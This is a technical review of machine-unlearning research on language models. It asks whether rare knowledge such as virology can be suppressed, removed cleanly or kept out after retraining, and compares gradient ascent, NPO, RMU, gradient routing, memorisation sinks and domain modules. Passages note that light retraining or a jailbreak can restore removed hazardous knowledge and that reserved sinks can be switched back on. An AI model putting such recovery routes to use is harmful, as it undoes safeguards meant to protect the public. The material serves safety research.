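Developers who want to remove knowledge from a trained model seldom pick out neurons or weights by hand. They usually train the model further, with an objective that penalises the unwanted knowledge, and let the optimiser decide which parameters to change. Experiments with such methods suggest that models lose rare facts sooner than frequent ones. It would be easy to conclude that the rare facts had parameters of their own, but "easier to unlearn" can mean several things:

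- Suppression is easier if the model stops giving the answer after less unlearning.
- Removal is cleaner if the model loses less of everything else along the way.
- Removal is more lasting if the answer does not return after a little further training.

Dedicated capacity should make removal cleaner. Most experiments have tested suppression.

### The unlearning objective

A typical method minimises a sum of two losses:

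*L* = *L*_forget + α · *L*_retain

The forget loss is high while the model still has the unwanted knowledge. The retain loss is usually the ordinary training loss on text the model should still handle well, and α sets its weight. Krishnan, Reddy and Mosbach (2025), in *Not All Data Are Unlearned Equally*, compared three forget losses for a question *x* with the answer *y*:

- Gradient ascent uses log *P*(*y*|*x*), which is the ordinary loss with its sign reversed. Minimising it makes the answer ever less likely, without limit.
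- SimNPO uses −(2/β) log σ(−β log *P*(*y*|*x*)/|*y*|), where |*y*| is the answer's length in tokens, σ is the S-shaped logistic function and β is a constant. (There is also an offset, which they set to zero.) Its push weakens as the answer becomes improbable.
- Refusal training uses the ordinary loss on the reply "I don't know".

The first two are more alike than they look, because at β = 0.1, the value used in most of the experiments, SimNPO's push stays above half strength until the average probability of the answer's tokens falls to about 1 in 59,000.

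### Invented biographies

Krishnan and colleagues first trained GPT-2-style models with 20 million to 210 million parameters on 10,000 invented biographies, along with questions about half the people. One group of biographies appeared ten times as often as the rest. By the end of training, the models could complete almost any biography correctly, and they answered about 80% of the questions they had not seen, with little difference between the frequent and rare groups.

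The researchers then made the model unlearn one attribute at a time, such as the employer, for either the frequent or the rare group. They used only questions for the unlearning, so they could test whether the model could still supply the attribute when completing a biography. In the 20-million-parameter model, gradient ascent brought the score on the targeted questions below 20% for both groups. But the score on completing biographies fell about 20 points further for the rare group, so the model retained more of the information about the frequent group.

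SimNPO gave similar results, and the difference between the groups persisted in the larger models. With refusal training, however, completion scores never fell below 98% for either group. Krishnan and colleagues suggest that the models had simply memorised "I don't know", a phrase absent from their training data, as the reply to these questions.

With gradient ascent and SimNPO, larger models also retained more of the text they were meant to unlearn. Their answers to the targeted questions got worse, but their biography completions degraded less than those of smaller models. A developer who tested such a model only with questions would overestimate how much it had forgotten, and the error would be greater for larger models.

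None of these biographies was rare by the standards of web text. Training made 100 passes over the data, so even each biography in the rare group appeared at least 100 times.

### Real facts in OLMo-7B

The second experiment used OLMo-7B. Krishnan and colleagues estimated each fact's frequency by counting how often its subject and answer occur within 200 tokens of each other in the training data.

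| Type of fact | Median count, rare group | Median count, frequent group |
|---|---|---|
| Capitals of countries | 4,897 | 1,749,344 |
| Mixed questions from Wikipedia | 226 | 185,913 |
| Authors of books | 124 | 21,362 |

They unlearned either the rare or the frequent facts and used facts of intermediate frequency as the retain set. For a similar loss of general ability, the model forgot the rare facts faster and more completely. Sometimes it also stopped giving the frequent answers, but it still scored at least 99% on true-or-false questions about them. The effect of refusal training also depended on frequency here, so the small models may well have been an exception because they had never seen the phrase.

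This is reasonable evidence for easier suppression, and some evidence for cleaner removal, because the comparison holds the damage roughly equal. But the damage is hard to measure. The model got noticeably worse at answering unrelated questions in its own words, while its scores on two multiple-choice tests did not fall. Krishnan and colleagues also measured damage on general tasks, but someone removing part of virology would worry more about damage to closely related facts.

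The rare facts were again fairly common. The median counts for all three rare groups are above 108 documents, the count at which Liu, Wang and colleagues could predict that OLMo-7B would recall an English fact. Some facts in the rare group are also better known than their counts suggest. Shakespeare's authorship of *Othello* has a count of 128 because the search used the play's full title. The experiment therefore compares well-known facts with extremely well-known ones. The Tarnby virus, with perhaps a dozen mentions, would fall far below both groups.

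### Why weak storage would look the same

Krishnan and colleagues expected frequently seen facts to be harder to unlearn because the model's "belief" in them is stronger. This explanation doesn't require frequent and rare facts to be stored in different parts of the network, and the mathematics of gradient ascent supports it.

Suppose an answer is a single token with probability *P*. The model computes a score for every token and converts the scores into probabilities. The derivative of log *P* with respect to the correct token's score is 1 − *P*. When gradient ascent begins to lower that score, the gradient therefore has a magnitude of 0.01 for a frequent fact with *P* = 0.99 and 0.2, or 20 times more, for a rare fact with *P* = 0.8. The retain loss opposes this change in the shared parameters, and a smaller gradient is less effective against it. Optimisers that rescale gradients will offset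 part of this difference, but probably not all of it.

The correct answer may also have had a smaller margin over the next most likely answer for the rare biographies, as in the ablations of relation neurons, so a smaller change would have been enough to make the answer wrong. The two groups of biographies could have had very different margins even with equal accuracy before unlearning.

Elhelo and colleagues found separate encodings of the same fact for different tasks, and frequent facts may also have more of these encodings. If so, unlearning a frequent fact through one kind of question would leave its other encodings intact. A rare fact would then be easier to suppress, even if its only encoding were entirely in shared parameters.

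A researcher could separate these explanations from dedicated capacity by unlearning rare and frequent facts to which the model gives the same probability in several formats. If removing the rare facts still did less damage to related knowledge, storage in a separate location would become a serious possibility. None of the frequency experiments matched facts in this way.

### Side damage

In *The Silence of the Facts*, Borisiuk, Savchenko and colleagues (2026) looked more closely at side damage. They ranked 11,600 facts from Wikidata by monthly page views of the subject's Wikipedia article. They fine-tuned Llama 3 models on all the facts, then made the models unlearn either the least or the most popular ones. They conclude that popular facts are harder to unlearn and that removing rare ones causes less side damage.

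Their own figures are more mixed. The table shows how many percentage points recall fell in the 8-billion-parameter model when they unlearned a tenth of the facts. Recall here is the word overlap between the model's answer and the correct one.

| Method | Rare facts: targets | Rare facts: retained facts | Popular facts: targets | Popular facts: retained facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent alone | 34 | 12 | 81 | 58 |
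| Gradient ascent with a retain loss | 12 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| NPO | 21 | 5 | 59 | 16 |
| RMU | 24 | 37 | 12 | 39 |

NPO, a method related to SimNPO, compares the model with its original version. RMU scrambles the model's internal activations on the forget set and penalizes changes to them on the retain set.

With gradient ascent alone and with NPO, the model forgot popular facts much more thoroughly than rare ones. Unlearning popular facts also made it lose more of the retained facts, as one would expect when it forgets more. Under NPO, each point of forgetting came with a loss of about a quarter of a point on retained facts, for both popular and rare facts. Only RMU clearly did worse with popular facts on both forgetting and retention.

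A fairer comparison holds the amount of forgetting constant. When Borisiuk and colleagues unlearned 15% of the facts with NPO at several learning rates, one run left recall at 5% for the rare targets and 19% for the retained facts. Another left recall at 6% for the popular targets and 22% for the retained facts. Both models had lost too much knowledge to be of practical use, but unlearning the rare facts did not preserve more of the retained ones.

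Gemma 7B behaved differently again. Gradient ascent lowered recall of rare facts from 46% to 25% and recall of popular facts only from 91% to 85%, so the rare facts were easier to suppress. But unlearning the rare facts lowered recall of retained facts by 10 points, while unlearning the popular ones did not lower it.

*What the "Spotless" Mind Remembers* (2025) also reports results that depend on the unlearning method. Facts with many connections to other facts, which tend to be the popular ones, were hard to unlearn by training the model towards generic answers. But gradient ascent with a penalty for drifting from the original model made the model forget these facts more than any others.

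Researchers who build unlearning tests sometimes assume that obscure facts can be removed more cleanly than well-known ones. *Unlearning That Lasts* (2025) introduces a test set on niche historical topics, such as the Cod Wars and the Battle of Talas, partly on the grounds that such facts are less interconnected than famous ones. The assumption may be correct, but the results from Llama and Gemma are too inconsistent to confirm it.

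### Facts from pretraining and from fine-tuning

Another problem with the Llama experiment is that the model learned most of the rare facts during fine-tuning. Before fine-tuning, the 8-billion-parameter model's recall was 54% on the most popular 15% of facts and only 5% on the least popular. Five passes over a small dataset raised both to nearly 100%. Unlearning the rare group therefore mostly tested the removal of recently learned facts, and it provides little evidence about how pretraining stores rare material.

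Models seem to lose knowledge from pretraining and knowledge from fine-tuning differently. *Are We Really Measuring Forgetting?* (2026) tested models that process both images and text, comparing real faces and landmarks with invented ones added by fine-tuning. Under unlearning, the models lost the invented ones much faster. If rare facts behaved like the invented ones, Llama should have lost them faster than popular facts, but it lost them more slowly under gradient ascent and NPO. Nobody seems to have explained this.

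In *Anatomy of Unlearning*, Borisiuk, Savchenko and colleagues (2026) built a larger benchmark, DUAL, to study the popularity and source of knowledge together. It contains 28,600 facts from Wikidata, graded by the number of Wikipedia links and by a language model's rating of each fact's prominence. When they fine-tuned a model on the facts to be forgotten before unlearning them, forgetting was smoother and the model retained 10% to 50% more of its other knowledge. Unlearning a pretrained model directly was unstable, as either the facts tended to come back or the model lost far more than intended.

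Oddly, teaching a model a fact again makes the fact easier to remove. Perhaps fine-tuning creates a recent, shared pathway for recalling many facts, which unlearning can then disable. Hazardous knowledge normally enters a model during pretraining, so whatever the reason, results from fine-tuned facts probably overstate how easy it is to remove.

### Wording and context

Frequent facts usually differ from rare ones in other ways too. In the biography experiment, the frequent group appeared in about ten wordings and the rare group in one, so either the repetition or the variety of wording could have made the frequent facts harder to unlearn.

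Wu, Garov and Chaudhuri (2026), in *Learning-Time Encoding Shapes Unlearning in LLMs*, varied the wording deliberately. They fine-tuned several models on invented facts about people, with either one or three wordings per fact, and then removed some of the facts. One of their methods was gradient ascent. The other trains a copy of the model to overfit the forget set and subtracts the resulting change in the weights:

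θ_unlearned = θ_original − *c*(θ_overfit − θ_original)

The constant *c* sets the strength. For each method, they increased the strength in steps, plotted how much remained of the target knowledge and of the knowledge the model was meant to keep, and summarised the curve as a single number. A value of 0.5 means the model lost both at the same rate.

Unlearning was harder when only the target facts had three wordings and easier when only the retained facts did. When all the facts had three wordings, unlearning worked better than when all had one. Extra wordings also meant extra exposures, so this experiment doesn't separate the effects of varied wording and repetition either. It does show that more exposure for everything can make removal easier. Ease of unlearning may depend on how well the model has learned the target compared with the knowledge to be kept. If so, a rare domain like virology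 would be easier to remove, since the model has seen general biology in far more wordings.

Shared context had a larger effect. When Wu and colleagues put several facts about a person in one paragraph and tried to remove only some of them, the score was close to 0.5 in all but one combination of method, model and dataset. With the same facts in separate texts, it was generally around 0.6 or higher. Removal also worked better when it covered the whole paragraph or when each fact had its own sentence.

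Rarity could make this problem worse. A common fact appears next to many different facts, so the model may learn it separately from any of them. If only one paper describes the Tarnby virus, its host is always mentioned with the same other facts, perhaps including harmless details that the developer wants to keep. This is an inference from fine-tuned models, and Wu and colleagues note that they did not test pretraining.

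### Highly memorised examples

One well-known result seems to contradict all the evidence that rare knowledge is easier to suppress, but the conflict disappears once we look at what memorisation and success mean in that study. In *What makes unlearning hard and what to do about it*, Zhao, Kurmanji and colleagues (2024) found that the examples an image classifier has memorised most, which are often atypical, are harder to unlearn. If rare knowledge resembles these examples, it should be harder to unlearn too.

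Zhao and colleagues use Feldman's definition of memorisation, which measures how much training on an example helps the model get that example right. Suppose 1,000 documents state that HIV causes AIDS. Removing any one of them would make almost no difference, so each has a memorisation score near zero, even though the model reproduces the fact very reliably. If only one document mentions the Tarnby virus's host and the model has learned it, that document's score is near 1. Documents stating a rare fact that the model has learned therefore score higher than documents stating a common one.

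Success, for Zhao and colleagues, means matching a model retrained without the forget set. Let *d* be the absolute difference in accuracy between the unlearned and the retrained model. Their score is

(1 − *d*_forget)(1 − *d*_retain)(1 − *d*_test)

where the subscripts stand for the forget set, the retain set and new images. A perfect match scores 1.

An original model might correctly classify every image in two forget sets, one of typical images and one of atypical images. A model retrained without the typical images might still get 98% of them right, since it can infer their labels from similar images. Leaving the original model unchanged then scores 0.98, assuming no difference on the other two sets. A model retrained without the atypical images might get only 20% of them right, so leaving the original unchanged scores 0.2. An algorithm that lowers accuracy on the atypical images to 50%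 scores 0.7, which is still worse than the score for doing nothing on the typical images.

The measured accuracies agree with the research on language models. Several algorithms substantially lowered accuracy on highly memorised images, while accuracy on the least memorised ones often stayed high. Krishnan and colleagues would count the first result as successful suppression and the second as failure. Zhao and colleagues count the second as success, because a retrained model would also get those images right. Two methods that assign wrong labels to the forget set reversed the usual ranking. They did better on highly memorised images, and on typical ones they pushed accuracy below the retrained model's. (Random strings likewise took longer to unlearn than ordinary sentences in the translation model.)

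The right standard depends on the purpose. Someone who asks for one photograph to be deleted has little reason to object if the model behaves as though it had never seen that photograph. A developer who wants to remove hazardous knowledge needs the model to be unable to produce it. The two standards are equivalent if the forget set contains every document from which the model could have learned the knowledge, because a model retrained without those documents would also be unable to produce it.

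Zhao and colleagues also measured how entangled the forget set and the retain set were in the network's next-to-last layer, by comparing the distance between the two sets with the spread within each. Unlearning was harder when the sets were more entangled. But entanglement was fairly high for all three groups of images, from the least to the most memorised, so even the most memorised images were not separate from the others, at least in that layer of an image classifier.

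### Whether the knowledge stays removed

Suppression may only block access to knowledge that remains in the weights. In *Unlearning Isn't Deletion* (2025), a little further training restored what a 6-billion-parameter model had unlearned through gradient ascent, although rephrased questions, a standard jailbreak and worked examples in the prompt did not. Testing the model only with different prompts would therefore have made the knowledge seem gone.

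Hazardous knowledge also returns after retraining. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) used WMDP, multiple-choice questions intended as a proxy for dangerous knowledge of biology, cybersecurity and chemistry. RMU and a variant of it lowered Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on the biology and cybersecurity questions, but modest retraining raised it again by 27 and 30 percentage points. Some other unlearned models recovered little, but only because unlearning had severely damaged their general abilities.

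No published experiment seems to compare relearning for rare and frequent facts. Krishnan and colleagues did not test relearning, and the finding that facts tend to return in pretrained models comes from comparing stages of training, not rare and frequent facts. The nearest result is from *Measure, Don't Optimize* (2026), which estimated how accessible unlearned facts remained inside a model. Models in which they were more accessible recovered more knowledge after retraining, but the measure could not predict which facts would return. The paper suggests that unlearning disables a retrieval pathway shared by many facts, and that retraining on a few of them reopens it for the rest. If so, a rare fact might return along with frequent ones even if it had been much easier to suppress.

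Zhao and colleagues saw a similar recovery in image classifiers. They applied one of the relabelling methods to the least memorised images, then to the more memorised groups. Accuracy on the first group fell, then rose again during the later steps, even though those steps did not train on that group. Presumably the model could infer the labels from the images it was still training on. A model might likewise recover the Tarnby virus's host from general knowledge of rodent viruses, if the host is typical, but it could not recover the year of discovery that way.

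A proper test would first suppress rare and frequent facts to the same level, because a gain in accuracy after retraining is hard to interpret when the starting points differ. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) makes this point about comparing methods. The researcher would then retrain the model on half of the facts in each group and test it on the other half. A model that had never seen any of the facts would get the same retraining, to show how much a model can learn or guess from the retraining alone. If accuracy on the rare facts left out of the retraining stayed at that model's level while accuracy on the frequent ones recovered, the rare facts would have been removed. Even then, the cause could be that the model had stored little about them in the first place.

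## Training a rare domain into its own parameters

Unlearning starts from a finished model, in which knowledge of virology may already depend on parameters also used for many other subjects. A developer who knows in advance which subject may need to be removed can choose, before training begins, which parameters will hold it. Experiments with such methods show whether a transformer can keep a rare domain separate, and what the drawbacks are. In this section, capacity means parameters, usually neurons that researchers reserve for one body of text.

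### Gradient routing

In ordinary training, any text can change any parameter. Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, restricted this by multiplying parts of the gradient by a mask that depends on the text. In the simplest case, the mask is 1 for the reserved parameters and 0 for the rest, so a virology text produces the update

θ_reserved ← θ_reserved − η∇*L*

θ_rest ← θ_rest

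The mask affects only the parameter updates. All the parameters are still used to predict the text, so the reserved neurons can build on the grammar and general biology encoded in the rest of the network.

Cloud and colleagues' procedure has three steps:

1. Expand: add neurons with random starting values to some of the layers.
2. Route: train the whole model from scratch. On chosen tokens from the target domain, reduce the learning rate of the original parameters in those layers, to zero or even below it.
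3. Ablate: delete the added neurons, then fine-tune briefly on other text to repair the damage.

They first tried this on a model with 28 million parameters and a set of children's stories, 20% of which mentioned trees, forests or woodland. When they labelled only some of these stories, routing removed the topic more thoroughly than filtering out the labelled ones did. But the model also became worse at the other stories, in proportion to how much text they routed.

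In a model with 700 million parameters, Cloud and colleagues routed just 20 tokens, such as "DNA", "virus" and "vaccine", to 80 neurons in each of the first eight layers. Deleting those neurons raised the loss by 1.69 on a set of biology papers and by 1.94 on general web text, so at first the damage was not specific to biology. After they fine-tuned the model for 32 steps on web text and retrained it on two of the biology papers, the remaining increases were 0.18 for biology and 0.03 for web text. Leaving the 20 routed tokens out of the calculation hardly changed the biology figure. The neurons had evidently stored more about biology than those 20 words, but the rest of the network had also come to rely on those neurons.

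### The cost of strict separation

In *Memorization Sinks*, Ghosal and colleagues tested a stricter division on the TinyStories data. Repeated stories updated only one group of MLP neurons, and all other stories updated only a second, general group. The resulting model predicted new stories much worse than a model with standard training, even with no neurons removed. If the data were the same as in their removal experiments, 39% of the documents the model saw were repeats, and the general neurons learned nothing from them.

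Switching off the neurons reserved for repeated stories made the model even worse at new stories, and the damage grew as training went on. This happens because the general neurons co-adapt with the reserved ones: they learn from errors in the whole network's output, which includes the reserved neurons' contribution. Suppose a token needs a score of 10 and the reserved neurons supply 3. The general neurons then learn to supply 7, so the score drops to 7 when the reserved neurons are switched off. Ghosal and colleagues prove that, in a simple linear network, deleting the neuron that holds a memorised example does not give the same network as training without that example, and that the difference grows with further training.

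A mask on the gradient determines which parameters a text can change, but it does not stop the rest of the network from depending on those parameters. To prevent that, the model must also be trained with the reserved parameters switched off.

### Memorisation sinks

Ghosal and colleagues instead propose a method that uses no gradient mask. It builds on example-tied dropout, described earlier for image classifiers. In their main experiment, 70% of the MLP neurons were active on every text. The others formed a pool of "sinks", and each text's identifier switched on a fixed 30% of that pool. A repeated story therefore always used the same sinks, but it shared them with many other stories. After training, the researchers switched off the whole pool.

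A story's details should collect in its sinks, although nothing forces them to. The sinks are active on fewer other texts than the shared neurons, so other text overwrites less of what the sinks learn. Once the sinks predict the story well, its loss is low and its gradient small, so the shared neurons stop relearning the story and gradually lose what they had learned of it. Each sink is also off most of the time, which makes the shared neurons less likely to rely on it.

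The model without its sinks predicted new stories about as well as a standard model. Its loss on the repeated stories was roughly 66% of the loss of a model that had never memorised them, so a good part of the memory remained. The method also needs fairly reliable identifiers. It still worked when the identifier was wrong in 10% of a story's appearances, but worked much less well at 50%.

In a larger test, Ghosal and colleagues trained models with 360 million and 1.7 billion parameters on general web data and a small amount of repeated children's stories, which served as the under-represented source. Repetition helped a standard model predict new children's stories. The models with sinks kept that benefit after the sinks were turned off, but lost at least half of their extra advantage on the exact stories they had seen. This is the ideal outcome for protecting copyright or privacy, but it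 would be a failure if the goal were to remove knowledge of virology, because the model would forget particular papers and stay good at the subject. The sinks collect different information depending on what the identifier stands for.

### Six million sources in one model

A follow-up paper, *Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models* (Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan, 2026), assigns sinks to sources instead of single passages. A source can be an article, a publisher or a cluster of related documents. The resulting models are called NULLs. The largest test used a 1-billion-parameter model and treated each of about 6 million Wikipedia articles as a source.

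In every layer, all articles used the same 500 neurons, and each article also used 100 "sink" neurons from a pool of 8,000, picked by a random-number generator seeded with the article's title. Two articles therefore share 1.25 sinks per layer on average, and each sink serves about 75,000 articles. Each article's combination of sinks is practically unique, though no single sink is. Deleting all of an article's sinks would remove about 1% of any other article's sinks on average.

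To test removal, Ghosal and colleagues ran the model with the sinks of the most similar other article and compared it with a model retrained without the target article. They counted a fact as present if the model gave the correct answer a higher probability than it gave, on average, to several plausible wrong ones. Changing the sinks removed most of the facts that the retrained model lacked, but not those that could be inferred or that other articles also stated. Gradient ascent and NPO damaged facts from similar articles about as fast as those from the target. If Wikipedia had an article on the Tarnby virus, switching its sinks off should remove the year of discovery but perhaps not the host, which a model might predict from related viruses.

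These facts were rare. Training covered 32 billion tokens in seven passes, so a fact stated once in the data came up about once per 4.6 billion tokens. That frequency is below the threshold that the invented biographies suggest for a model of this size, although preferring the right answer to a few wrong ones is much easier than producing it word for word.

A second model was trained on 3.8 billion tokens of web text and the seven Harry Potter books. The web text was divided by topic into 5,000 clusters, and the books formed one more. The books total roughly a million words, so one pass over them would be about 0.04% of the training text. With the books' sinks turned off, the model's loss on the books matched that of a model that had never trained on them, and it relearned them at the same rate as that model. By contrast, fine-tuning reversed unlearning by NPO within ten steps.

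The NULLs model averaged 56.0% accuracy on four standard benchmarks, compared with 55.5% for an ordinary transformer of the same size. The main limitation is that developers have to define the sources before training. Virology would be hard to remove if it were scattered across thousands of sources that also covered other topics. If the sinks are only switched off, anyone who has the model and knows an article's title can switch them back on.

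### Removing biology from a Wikipedia model

Shilov and colleagues applied gradient routing to a whole subject. They trained a model with 254 million parameters on English Wikipedia and reserved one of 32 attention heads and 64 of 4,096 MLP neurons in each layer for biology. Wikipedia's own topic classifier supplied the labels. Three rules governed training:

| Text | Reserved parameters during prediction | Parameters updated |
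|---|---|---|
| Articles labelled as biology | on | reserved only |
| A random tenth of the other articles | off | all others |
| The remaining articles | on | all |

The second rule guards against co-adaptation. The third lets the reserved parameters learn from biology that appears in other articles. An earlier method by Cloud and colleagues blocked gradients at the neurons' activations, which also distorts the updates to earlier layers. Shilov and colleagues instead computed every gradient normally and then set those of the protected parameters to zero. On Wikipedia, the earlier method produced a model with about the same losses as one trained for a fifth as long without biology articles.

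Two filters served as baselines for the method. One removed only biology articles, and the other also removed medicine, chemistry and earth science. The table shows how much less compute an unfiltered model would have needed to predict each kind of text equally well. The aim is a high figure for biology and low figures for everything else.

| Method | Biology | Related sciences | General knowledge |
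|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow filter | 95% | 7% | −10% |
| Broad filter | 96% | 67% | −15% |
| Reserved parameters, deleted | 99% | 38% | 5% |

The filtered models did better than the unfiltered one on general knowledge because they spent the saved training steps on more of it. The new method caused only a small loss in general knowledge, which a developer would probably check first, of 5% or 6% (the paper gives both figures). The loss in related sciences was larger, and much larger than with the narrow filter. Part of that loss was biology from medical and environmental articles, which the method is supposed to remove. The rest may have been ordinary medicine and chemistry that the model had learned to process with the reserved parameters.

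The removal was durable. Shilov and colleagues fine-tuned each model on an equal mixture of biology and other text until it predicted biology as well as the unfiltered model had. The model with deleted parameters needed 92 million tokens of biology, about two-thirds of the roughly 137 million in the Wikipedia biology articles in the original data. The broadly filtered model needed as many, the narrowly filtered one needed 85 million, and the model that had undergone RMU unlearning needed 13 million. The model with deleted parameters relearned slowly partly because it was slightly worse in general. When the researchers compared it with a less trained version of the narrowly filtered model that had the same loss on general knowledge, the two took about equally long. The one with deleted parameters recovered faster at first, apparently because some of its biology was easy to restore.

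Strict masking also limited how much biology the model learned. With the reserved parameters still in place, it predicted biology no better than an unfiltered model trained with 15% of the compute, so much of what was missing after the deletion had never been in the model. A looser version reserved 256 neurons per layer and let biology text also update the embeddings and the second matrix of each MLP. Before deletion, this version predicted biology as well as an unfiltered model trained with 70% of the compute, and deletion reduced that figure to 12%. A developer who wants to offer the subject to vetted users would need something like the looser version.

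Biology made up 3.7% of the tokens, a larger share than Shilov and colleagues think a hazardous domain would have. That is about 15 times virology's share in the experiments by Roland and colleagues.

### Modules for four rare domains

Roland and colleagues came closest to testing a rare domain. They used the data described earlier, in which virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and Lisp each made up 0.25%. In their 800-million-parameter model, every layer had a core MLP and four small modules, one per domain, each a tenth as wide as the core. The output of the layer was a sum,

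*h*_out = core(*h*_in) + Σᵢ *m*ᵢ · moduleᵢ(*h*_in)

where *m*ᵢ is 1 if module *i* is on and 0 if it is off. On a batch of virology text, the core and the virology module were on. The module always learned from the batch, and the core (which here includes the attention heads and embeddings) learned from it half the time. On general text, the core learned from every batch, and in a fifth of batches a randomly chosen module was on and learned too.

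With the virology module on, the compute ratio for virology was about 0.98. With it off, the model did about as well on virology as one trained on filtered data. The core's compute ratio on general text stayed close to 1 in both cases. Gradually raising *m*ᵢ from 0 to 1 steadily improved the model's performance on the module's domain without changing its performance on general text. Modules gave results close to those of filtering in models from 50 million to 5 billion parameters.

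Both probabilities in the training scheme matter. Roland and colleagues varied them in the smaller model trained on children's stories, where four of 48 topics had modules. This table shows what happened when they changed how often a topic's stories updated the core:

| Topic batches that update the core | General stories | Topic, module on | Topic, module off | Module off, after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
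| None | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.69 | 0.78 |
| 30% | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.86 |
| All | 0.97 | 1.04 | 0.89 | 0.97 |
| (Filtered models) | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.78 | 0.87 |

Total separation made the model worse at everything, including the topics it was meant to keep. Ghosal and colleagues saw a stronger form of this effect. The model also did worse on the removed topics than the filtered models, which had never seen those stories, so the drop probably reflects a weaker core rather than better removal.

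The second probability, which sets how often a module is on during general text, affects how much the core and the modules co-adapt. When no module was on during general text, the core did well alone (a ratio of 0.98) but badly with a module running (0.87). Moderate values brought both ratios to about 0.93. When some module was on for every general batch, the core came to depend on the modules, and its ratio fell to 0.79 with them all off.

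#### How rare the domains were in practice

The model trained on more of each domain than the domain's share of the data suggests. Roland and colleagues sampled Lisp at four times its natural share and the other three domains at three times theirs, which raised the four together from 1% of the training text to about 3.25%. Each domain had only 40 million training tokens. The paper describes a single epoch, but the model must have gone through each domain about three or four times. Each fact in these domains therefore appeared three or four times as often as it would have in the natural mixture, which could be enough for some facts to pass the threshold for storage.

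The extra sampling was needed because most runs used only one kind of text in each update, so virology appeared only in occasional updates. A 200-million-parameter model trained this way, with domains at their natural share, had a compute ratio of only 0.75 on the domains it was supposed to keep. Mixing different kinds of text within each update raised that ratio to 1.11, while the ratio for removed domains stayed at about 0.7. The researchers suspect that general text had diluted the small signal each module receives. That can't be the whole explanation, because an ordinary model without modules also dropped to 0.76 when its updates weren't mixed. Rare text seems to be harder to learn when it arrives in clumps, as Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues found with their artificial tasks.

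Repetition therefore does not seem necessary for separation, but the evidence is one run of one small model. Separation was also incomplete. With its modules off, the model had a ratio of 0.69, against 0.61 for a same-sized model never trained on the removed domains. The comparison model was slightly weaker on general text, which may account for some of the gap, but the core had probably also learned a little about the domains.

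That comparison model came from a simpler method, in which Roland and colleagues trained a core on general text alone, froze it, and then trained a small set of extra weights on each domain. With complete labels, this worked about as well as the modules. A small set of weights added after the core is trained can therefore learn a rare domain, at least when the domain has so little text. The modules did better when several domains were on at once, and the two methods also differed when labels were missing.

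### Absorption

Labels will always miss some of the virology in a corpus, and a filter leaves that text in the training data. Gradient routing seems to cope better, and Cloud and colleagues proposed an explanation they call absorption:

1. Labelled virology text builds features in the reserved parameters that are useful for virology in general.
2. When the model reads an unlabelled virology text, those features are active too and predict part of it.
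3. Less error is left to correct, so the other parameters learn less about virology from that text.

An early sign of it came when Cloud and colleagues routed only the token "California" to one dimension of a model's residual stream. The tokens most closely aligned with that dimension later included "Oregon", "Texas" and "Sacramento", which they had not routed. A failure in DEMix, an older design, also supports the second step. DEMix trains a separate expert on labelled text and passes everything else through a general one. Unlabelled stories about trees never reached the tree expert, so it could not help predict them, and deleting it did nothing to remove the topic unless every story was labelled.

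Shilov and colleagues measured the effect in their bilingual model, trained on English and Spanish children's stories. When a fifth of the Spanish text, 144 million tokens, had no label, the model without its reserved parameters performed as well on Spanish as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens, so less than 1% of the information had leaked into the other parameters. Leakage was lower in larger models, though the largest had only 64 million parameters.

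Shilov and colleagues also measured gradients without the mask, relative to the size of the parameters. Spanish text gave the reserved parameters much larger gradients than English text, as absorption predicts. But the other parameters received gradients of similar size from both languages, which is odd if those parameters learn almost nothing from Spanish. They suggest that the direction of the gradients matters more than their size. Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, saw no such clear separation in another setting and call their own evidence for absorption weak.

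Spanish is a poor proxy for a rare domain. It supplied more than half of the tokens and shares hardly any words with English, so the reserved parameters had plenty of training data and an easy cue for when to activate.

In a more relevant experiment, Roland and colleagues removed half of the labels from the data for a 400-million-parameter model. Unlabelled text passed through the core and all the modules, and updated all of them. With the modules off, the compute ratio on the four domains was 0.60, compared with 0.85 both for a model trained with the corresponding filter and for the method that trains a core first. Judging by the fully filtered models of similar size, perfect labels would have given a ratio of about 0.5. The modules therefore achieved most of the reduction that perfect labels would have. A weaker core cannot explain the difference between modules and filtering, since their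 ratios on general text were 0.96 and 0.99.

Each domain had about 20 million tokens at this model size, so about 10 million labelled tokens per domain were enough to start the process. For it to work, Roland and colleagues had to make the modules much smaller, each 1.25% the size of an ordinary MLP. They do not explain why. All the modules were active on unlabelled text, most of which was general, so large modules would probably have taken over general processing that the model then lost. The researchers also did not check directly whether absorption was the cause.

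### Whether rarity helps

A rare domain has a clear advantage because withholding less text from the general parameters does less harm to general ability. General ability fell sharply when 39% of the documents were withheld, fell by the equivalent of about 5% of compute when biology's 3.7% of tokens were withheld, and hardly changed with four domains that made up 1% of the data. These experiments differ in too many ways for a proper comparison, but Cloud and colleagues found the same relationship within a single experiment.

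The disadvantage is that a module for a rare domain has little text to learn from. In the 800-million-parameter model, each module had enough capacity, with 49 million parameters, but only 40 million tokens of text, which is far too few to learn English, let alone biology. A small module therefore works only as an addition to a shared core that has already learned nearly everything else in a virology paper. When Roland and colleagues trained a DEMix model, whose experts cannot draw on a shared core, its compute ratio on the children's story topics it was meant to keep was 0.18.

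One experiment comes close to varying rarity itself. Roland and colleagues gave modules to between 4 and 20 story topics while holding the topics' combined share at 20%, so each topic's share fell from 5% to 1%. Performance on the topics stayed around 0.9 with their modules on. With the modules off, it rose modestly, staying between 0.65 and 0.74, so separation got slightly worse as topics became rarer. Roland and colleagues attribute this to having less text to isolate each topic, but some of the added topics may also have been easier to learn from other stories. Either way, a fivefold drop in frequency made little difference. Nobody has tried the same with real domains at 1%, 0.1% and 0.01% of the text.

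### What this implies for ordinary training

According to the sharing argument, capacity is too scarce for a rare domain to have its own. These experiments count against a strong form of that claim. Shilov and colleagues reserved some of the model's normal parameters instead of adding new ones, and in the half-labelled experiment the core and the four modules together were exactly as wide as an ordinary MLP. General ability suffered little in either case. A network of ordinary size can therefore keep a rare domain largely separate, so if ordinary training mixes that domain with everything else, scarce capacity is not enough to explain why.

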